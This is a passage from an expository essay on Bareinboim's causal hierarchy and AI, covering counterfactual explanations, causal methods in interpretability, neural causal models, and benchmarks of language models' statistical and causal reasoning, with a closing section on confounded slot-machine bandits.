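SHAP's failure here is serious because the two classifiers differ in the respect an engineer would care about. Others have criticized such tools on similar grounds. In *Counterfactual explanability of black-box prediction models*, Gao and Zhao (2025) describe most existing explanation tools as associational and use two paradoxical examples to argue that such tools are generally inadequate. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani and colleagues (2025) learn a causal graph to separate the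 features that influence a model's predictions from those that are only associated with them.

The case for layer 3 is weaker. Most of the improvement comes from moving to layer 2, with a method that Bareinboim also helped develop in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2022). Layer 3 adds a correction for the zeros. There is good reason to expect one because, as *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value* (2022) points out, interventional values describe average effects and do not apply to a change in an individual output. But a range that includes 0 only means that colour *may* have had no effect, and such a range can be wide. In the loan example, a rejected woman's sex scores 0 in one model and 0.5 in the other, so an outside auditor can conclude only that the score lies between 0 and 0.5.

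Lee and colleagues also tested two classifiers that judge whether a person's mouth is open, using 20 photographs for each combination of smiling or not and mouth open or closed. One classifier was trained normally, and the other on data reweighted to remove the link between smiling and an open mouth. The counterfactual values distinguished the two classifiers, but the other methods generally did not. However, the standard of correctness was what the engineers in the story expected, and nobody knew the true answer for each photograph.

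A simpler test for the digits is to recolour them, run both classifiers again and see which classifier's predictions change. This is an intervention, but it needs no Shapley values and hardly any causal theory.

### Opening up the network

The recolouring test suggests a broader objection to Bareinboim's view. Nobody can rerun a person's life with a different sex, but engineers can intervene on any part of a neural network. They can also record everything that plays the role of U, such as the rest of the input, the weights and the random seed. In the loan example, that would be enough to answer the layer-3 question about a single applicant.

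Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how neural networks compute their outputs, already use this advantage. Yet in 2025 Bareinboim called most of the field's methods "oblivious to causality". The description fits methods that only observe a network, such as training a small classifier to detect whether the network's internal activity contains information about smiling. If the classifier succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not be using it.

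It does not fit activation patching, in which a researcher runs a network on two inputs, copies one component's activity from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output changes. This is a do-operation on a component, with the rest of the case held fixed. The idea also predates 2025. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (2023) lists causal mediation analysis, which traces an effect through intermediate steps, among the methods for looking inside networks.

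Atticus Geiger and co-authors go further with causal abstraction, which tests whether a short causal model describes what a network does. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the researcher's hypothesis is that it starts by adding the first two. The researcher finds where that subtotal seems to be stored, runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3, and replaces the activity there with the activity from a run on 4 + 5 + 1. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. Passing this test is much stronger evidence for the short model than a correlation, though other models may also fit. Geiger's co-authors include Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard, who wrote the hierarchy paper with Bareinboim, so this part of the field is surely aware of causality.

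Language models complicate the objection slightly, because they usually choose their words partly at random. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, notes that a language model can be perfectly described as a causal model in which the prompt causes the output. With the randomness switched off, one can easily find out what the model would have answered to another prompt by running it on that prompt. With the randomness on, the answer depends on how one treats the noise. For example, if a model is equally likely to answer yes or no to each of two prompts and has just answered yes to one, one needs an assumption about the noise to say whether it would have answered yes to the other.

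Beckers proposes running the model again, which gives yes half the time. A rival method reuses the same random numbers for both prompts, and then the answer is always yes. The output probabilities are the same either way, much as in the loan example. But here the engineers can inspect the random-number generator, so they aren't missing a fact about the world and only have to choose which counterfactual is useful. Beckers argues that reusing the random numbers favours answers close to the original. This helps when comparing models but hinders explanation, where the aim is to find a small change in the prompt that greatly changes the answer. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026), which extends counterfactual Shapley values to sequences of actions, makes a choice similar to Beckers's. It keeps the recorded events as long as the replayed situation matches the original and draws new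 ones where it differs.

Rerunning a model can also test its explanations of its own behavior. One can ask the model how it would have answered a different prompt, then try that prompt. This requires access to the model but no causal diagram of the outside world. Beckers cites a 2025 evaluation in which language models did rather poorly at such self-explanations.

Bareinboim's best reply is that people's questions are often about the outside world as well as the network. *From Black-box to Causal-box* (Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that calls a face attractive if the person is smiling or has high cheekbones. The rule is fully open to inspection. Suppose the classifier is given a photograph of a smiling man with high cheekbones. Had he not been smiling, it would still have called him attractive only if his cheekbones still looked high. In one model of how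 faces work the chance of that is 30%, and in another it is 50%. Both models fit the same data and the same causal diagram, and no experiment on the classifier can show which is right, because the classifier is the same in both.

Hwang and colleagues propose restricting which features the classifier uses. They prove that the question "what if W had been different?" has a single answer, computable from observational data, if and only if the classifier uses only W and features that W does not affect. In this example, it could use smiling and gender but not cheekbones. Applying the rule requires knowing only what smiling affects, which is much less than the full diagram that transportability usually requires. The restriction makes the classifier less accurate. In a test with synthetic images, the classifier that used every feature predicted best, but estimates of what it would have predicted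 for a different digit were badly wrong.

Hwang and colleagues also prove that a black-box model, which works directly from pixels, never meets their standard. This result is limited because the standard allows only observational data. Someone who can edit the photograph and rerun the model can find out how it responds to any particular face, but not which face the man would have had.

Under this remedy, if the bank's system had to answer "would I have got the loan if I had been a man?", it could use the applicant's sex but nothing that sex affects. Going by the census diagram, it could not use education, occupation or hours worked, which a lender would want to know.

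## Can deep learning and large language models acquire causal knowledge?

Bareinboim wants to combine neural networks with hand-drawn causal diagrams rather than replace the networks, and he has worked on this with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. In his view, a network can represent causal knowledge but can't acquire it just by fitting observations. Language models are the hardest case for this view because their training text includes a lot of writing about causes.

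### Networks with a diagram built in

*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) introduces neural causal models. Each observed variable has its own neural network, which computes it from its direct causes and from random numbers between 0 and 1 that stand in for the hidden factors. If two networks receive the same random number, their variables have a hidden common cause. The paper proves that for any structural causal model, some neural causal model gives the same answers at all three layers of the hierarchy.

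But many other neural causal models fit the same observations, just as two different models fitted the matching coins. Xia and colleagues prove that the causal hierarchy theorem therefore holds for neural causal models too.

They remedy this by building the causal diagram into the model. One variable's network receives another variable as input only if the diagram has an arrow between them, and two networks share a random number only if a dashed arrow connects their variables. To test whether the diagram and the data are enough to determine an effect, they train two copies of the model to reproduce the data, one making the estimated effect as small as possible and the other making it as large as possible. If the two estimates match, the effect is identifiable.

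In the coin example, suppose the diagram allows both an arrow from X to Y and a hidden common cause. One copy would then give a probability of 0.5 that Y = 1 under do(X = 1), and the other would give 1, so the data can't determine this probability. If the diagram ruled out a hidden common cause, both copies would give 1. In principle this method can decide every case that the do-calculus can, but someone still has to supply the diagram.

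Bareinboim uses the phrase "fundamental problem of generative AI" to extend the same point to systems that produce images and text. A generative model can match its training data perfectly and still mispredict the effects of a change. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) describes a collection of portraits in which the older people tend to be men and the younger ones women. If someone asks how a particular young woman would look if she were older, a model that follows these correlations may turn her into a man. Age affects hair colour but not gender, so the edit may turn her hair grey but should leave her gender unchanged.

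Pan and Bareinboim prove that images and labels can't determine the right edit, even when the diagram is added. For example, suppose 10% of young people and 60% of old people have grey hair, with no confounding. Of the young people without grey hair, the share who would have it if they were old could be anywhere from 56% to 67%. Pan and Bareinboim therefore settle for approximate edits that keep the features a user cares about consistent with the diagram.

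### What language models know about populations

Ordinary language models have no causal diagram built into them. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, which Bareinboim co-authored, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models have learned the statistics of the US population, which is more basic than causal knowledge. They made 169 tasks from ten datasets on subjects such as income, health, drug use, household finances, political views, jobs and arrests. In 75 tasks, the model has to give the distribution of one variable for each value of another, such as marijuana use by age. The other 94 concern a yes-or-no outcome for people described by two to five characteristics.

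The researchers questioned the models in two ways. The first was to ask a question, such as whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, and read off the probability the model gave to each answer as its next word. If "yes" got 1% and "no" got 3%, they counted that as a 25% chance of "yes". The second was to ask for the probability directly and have the model choose a range, such as 0% to 5%.

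The score compares the model's error with that of a guess that needs no knowledge:

score = 100 × max(1 − model's error / uninformed guess's error, 0)

The uninformed guess is that all answers are equally likely. On the 94 harder tasks, it can instead be that everyone gives the more common answer, if that is closer to the truth. A model scores 100 if its answers are statistically indistinguishable from those in the survey.

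| Best average score | 75 tasks with one characteristic | 94 tasks with two to five |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word probabilities | 22 | 17 |
| Asking for the probability | 41 | 33 |

The scoring is strict for rare outcomes. If 10% of a group have a disease, a model that estimates 15% scores 50, and one that estimates 20% scores 0, because an estimate of 0% would be equally close. The next-word method is even stricter, because a model that had learned the exact rate would still score 0 if it always answered "no", the more likely answer. The scores for direct questions are therefore fairer.

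Even those results are poor. Plečko and colleagues also calculated the score for someone who knows only the overall average of each outcome and gives that average for every group. On the 63 harder tasks given to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, this approach would score 46. The two OpenAI models did better than the open ones, but every model would score close to zero if 46 were counted as zero.

Web search did not help in the one test of it. Plečko and colleagues let GPT-4.1 search the web on 11 tasks where it had scored 0, and it scored 0 on all of them again. But these were among its worst tasks, and the score is 0 whenever the error is at least as large as an uninformed guess's, so a drop from three times that error to just above it would not show. An agent that writes code could also download the survey and calculate the rates instead of searching for them.

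GPT-4.1 and o4-mini came out in April 2025, and the open models, which include Llama 3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Phi-4, are no newer. The scores come from models well behind those of late 2026.

### From population statistics to causal knowledge

Plečko and colleagues argue from these scores that the models lack layer-1 knowledge, and that the hierarchy theorem therefore implies that their knowledge of layers 2 and 3 is "also limited". According to the second part of their version of the theorem, causal assumptions do not determine counterfactuals or the effects of actions without the observational distribution. They infer that if a model's distribution differs from the true one, its answers about actions or counterfactuals are not guaranteed to be correct.

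This second part is an addition. The theorem is about what lower layers leave undetermined, and the version in Xia and colleagues has no such part. The addition is true, but for a much simpler reason. A diagram with an arrow from aspirin to relief doesn't show how often aspirin works. A trial would supply that figure without any population survey.

The corollary also means only that a model isn't guaranteed to be right, and it still can be. For example, someone may know from a trial that a drug raises survival from 30% to 40% without knowing how many people take it. Small errors in the statistics may not matter much either. If a model in the earlier hypertension example put the share of patients with hypertension at 30% instead of 24%, but had everything else right, it would calculate that the drug lowers survival from about 42% to 31%, instead of from 40% to 25%. That result would still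 be a reason not to give the drug.

One version of the argument is sound. Complete knowledge of layer 2 includes layer 1, because leaving everything alone is one of the possible actions, so a model that is wrong about the population can't have complete layer-2 knowledge. No epidemiologist has complete layer-2 knowledge either. Plečko and colleagues state that they did not investigate whether the models have correct causal knowledge. Their results are strongest as evidence against using a language model's guesses in place of data to estimate an effect.

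### Learning about causes from text

In the hierarchy theorem, observations are records of the variables themselves, such as who took aspirin and whose headache went away. A language model is also trained passively, but on text that includes layer-2 results, such as the findings of medical trials. Other texts describe parts of causal diagrams, such as smoking causing cancer. A language model can therefore have a lot of causal information even though nobody gave it a diagram. It may or may not also have a causal model, which would let it work out answers that nobody has written down.

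Two papers from 2023 made the optimistic case. Emre Kıcıman and co-authors found that GPT-4 could tell which of two named variables causes the other with 97% accuracy, better than the statistical methods they compared it with. Andrew Lampinen and co-authors trained agents purely to imitate an expert who first experimented and then pursued a goal. In new situations, the agents ran their own experiments and used causal links that were absent from their training data. They had learned how to experiment from passive data, though they still had to act to learn about a new situation. Richens and Everitt's theorem is another reason for optimism, since it shows that any agent robust to enough changes must have acquired a causal model somehow.

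In the same year, Matej Zečević and co-authors objected that language models may be "causal parrots", which repeat causal statements from their training text without understanding the mechanisms. GPT-4's 97% score can't rule this out, because the variables had names, such as altitude and temperature, and people have written about most of them.

### Tests on newly generated problems

One way to rule out parroting is to generate new problems by computer. CLadder, a program from 2023, produces yes-or-no questions at all three layers from randomly chosen diagrams and probabilities. Recent reasoning models regularly get more than 90% of them right. Clarke, Karn and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) that these scores are poor evidence of causal reasoning, because many CLadder questions about average effects can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities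 in the text. A random forest, a simple statistical method, answered 87% correctly using only superficial features of the questions.

Clarke and colleagues then removed the description of the causal structure and the background conditions, and the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed all the probabilities, which made the answer impossible to calculate, the models still did clearly better than chance. In one case, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" took GPT-5.2 from always right to almost always wrong. On CounterBench, a similar set of counterfactual questions, leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about the same as coin flips.

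Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the models saw CLadder questions in training and learned the patterns the program produces. They can't check this, because the companies don't publish their training data. The explanation also fits poorly with one of their own results. The random forest, which certainly learned superficial patterns, scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so the language models can't be relying on the same patterns. The CounterBench prompts also asked for one-word answers, which may have kept the models from reasoning through the questions. Still, high scores on CLadder alone are now weak evidence that a model can reason about causes.

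*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) presents a more demanding test. For each problem, a program generates a new structural causal model, a story that describes it, and a table of data. The agent reads the story, writes code to analyze the data, and answers questions from all three layers. Some questions have no single answer given the diagram and data, and the agent has to say so.

All twelve models tested recovered the causal structure from the stories almost perfectly, but they differed in how well they identified which questions could be answered. On right-or-wrong questions, including the unanswerable ones, GPT-6 Astra scored 96% in an exam modelled on real research and 90% in a harder one. The other models scored 59–81% in the first and 47–85% in the second. Some models that got nearly every answerable question right recognized only about half of the unanswerable ones.

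The most common reasoning error was claiming that an effect was identifiable when it was not, usually in stories like this one. A subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, irrigation increases soil erosion, and an unmeasured soil property influences both irrigation and erosion. The subsidy is an *instrument*, meaning it affects the outcome only through the treatment. The models may have made this error because they learned the textbook formula for this situation better than the further assumption it needs, for instance that irrigation has the same effect on every field.

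These results are hard to reconcile with the parrot objection, at least for the best model. The causal models were new, so the answers can't have been in any training text. But the stories supplied the causal structure, so the test shows that a model can use a diagram, not that it can discover one from data. An agent that extracts a diagram from a story, applies the rules of identification and writes a program to estimate the effect does much of what Bareinboim recommends. Unlike his neural causal models, it doesn't need the diagram built into the network.

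Models perform worse when the questions are less precisely defined. In *METER* (2026), which tests causal reasoning about a given context, Gemini 3 Pro identified causal relations with 93.5% accuracy, close to the human 95.8%. On counterfactual questions, Qwen3-Next-Thinking scored 72.5%, while people averaged 91.0%. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) used open-ended questions about the long-run consequences of imagined changes, and the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 64.6 out of 100. Neither result includes GPT-6 Astra.

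This evidence bears on Bareinboim's doubt that highly general AI is close, although his 2025 keynote abstract, published by AUAI, proposes no test that could settle the question. Success in mathematics is only indirect evidence, since a proof doesn't depend on hidden facts about the world. Success in medical diagnosis is more relevant, but inferring a disease from symptoms and test results is mostly a layer-1 task, while choosing a treatment involves layer 2. The *CausalDS* results are the most direct evidence because they concern causal reasoning, the first of his five capabilities. They weaken the case for doubt about that capability, but not about the fifth, learning causal structures and variables.

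### Agents that run their own experiments

An AI agent that can experiment doesn't depend on text or on other people's records, but Bareinboim argues that experiments can miss something too. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes an imaginary casino with two slot machines. A gambler's preferred machine depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking. The machines detect both conditions and adjust their payouts accordingly. The four combinations are equally common, and the gamblers are unaware of the pattern.

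| Gambler | Lights | Preferred machine | Chance of winning on it | Chance on the other machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | First | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | Second | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk | Off | Second | 20% | 40% |
| Drunk | Blinking | First | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their preference win 15% of the time. If inspectors assign people to machines at random, each machine pays out 30% of the time, the legal minimum. An ordinary learning algorithm that experiments with the two machines also finds no difference between them and stays at 30%. But a gambler who always plays the machine they were *not* about to choose wins 45% of the time.

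That figure follows from the other two. Let q be the chance of winning on the first machine for gamblers who prefer the second. Half of all gamblers prefer each machine, so the random trial gives

0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × q = 0.30

and q = 0.45. This is a layer-3 quantity, because it concerns what would happen to people if they acted against their actual inclination. With two machines, the casino's records and the trial are enough to calculate it, even if nobody in the trial recorded what the gamblers had intended. With more machines they generally aren't, and one has to ask people what they intend and then randomize.

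A standard learning algorithm that receives the intention as an input does nearly as well as the causal method. In simulations of 1,000 plays, the standard algorithm without that input won about 150 fewer plays than the best possible policy. With the input, it won 11 fewer (a success rate of roughly 44%), and the causal method won about 1 fewer (roughly 45%). The causal method also started with more data, because it used the records of gamblers who had followed their preference and the standard algorithm did not.

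In the published NIPS reviews of *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, one reviewer objected that once the learner can see the intention, the problem is "just" a contextual bandit, a task in which a learner gets some information before each choice. In their response, Bareinboim and his co-authors agreed that ordinary contextual learners can solve it. Their contribution was to distinguish an intended action from an executed one and to provide a way to reuse old records. Their method needs no causal diagram, as they pointed out, so the example doesn't show that an agent must have one.

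Using an agent's intention as evidence suits people better than software. A gambler's intention is informative because drink and blinking lights influence it, and nobody records them. Engineers can record everything that a software agent's choices depend on. If the lights affect its choice, they are among its inputs, and it can learn from them directly. Intention is more useful to a system that takes over decisions from people. A doctor's first inclination about a patient may reflect something missing from the medical record, so the system should ask for that inclination before choosing a treatment.
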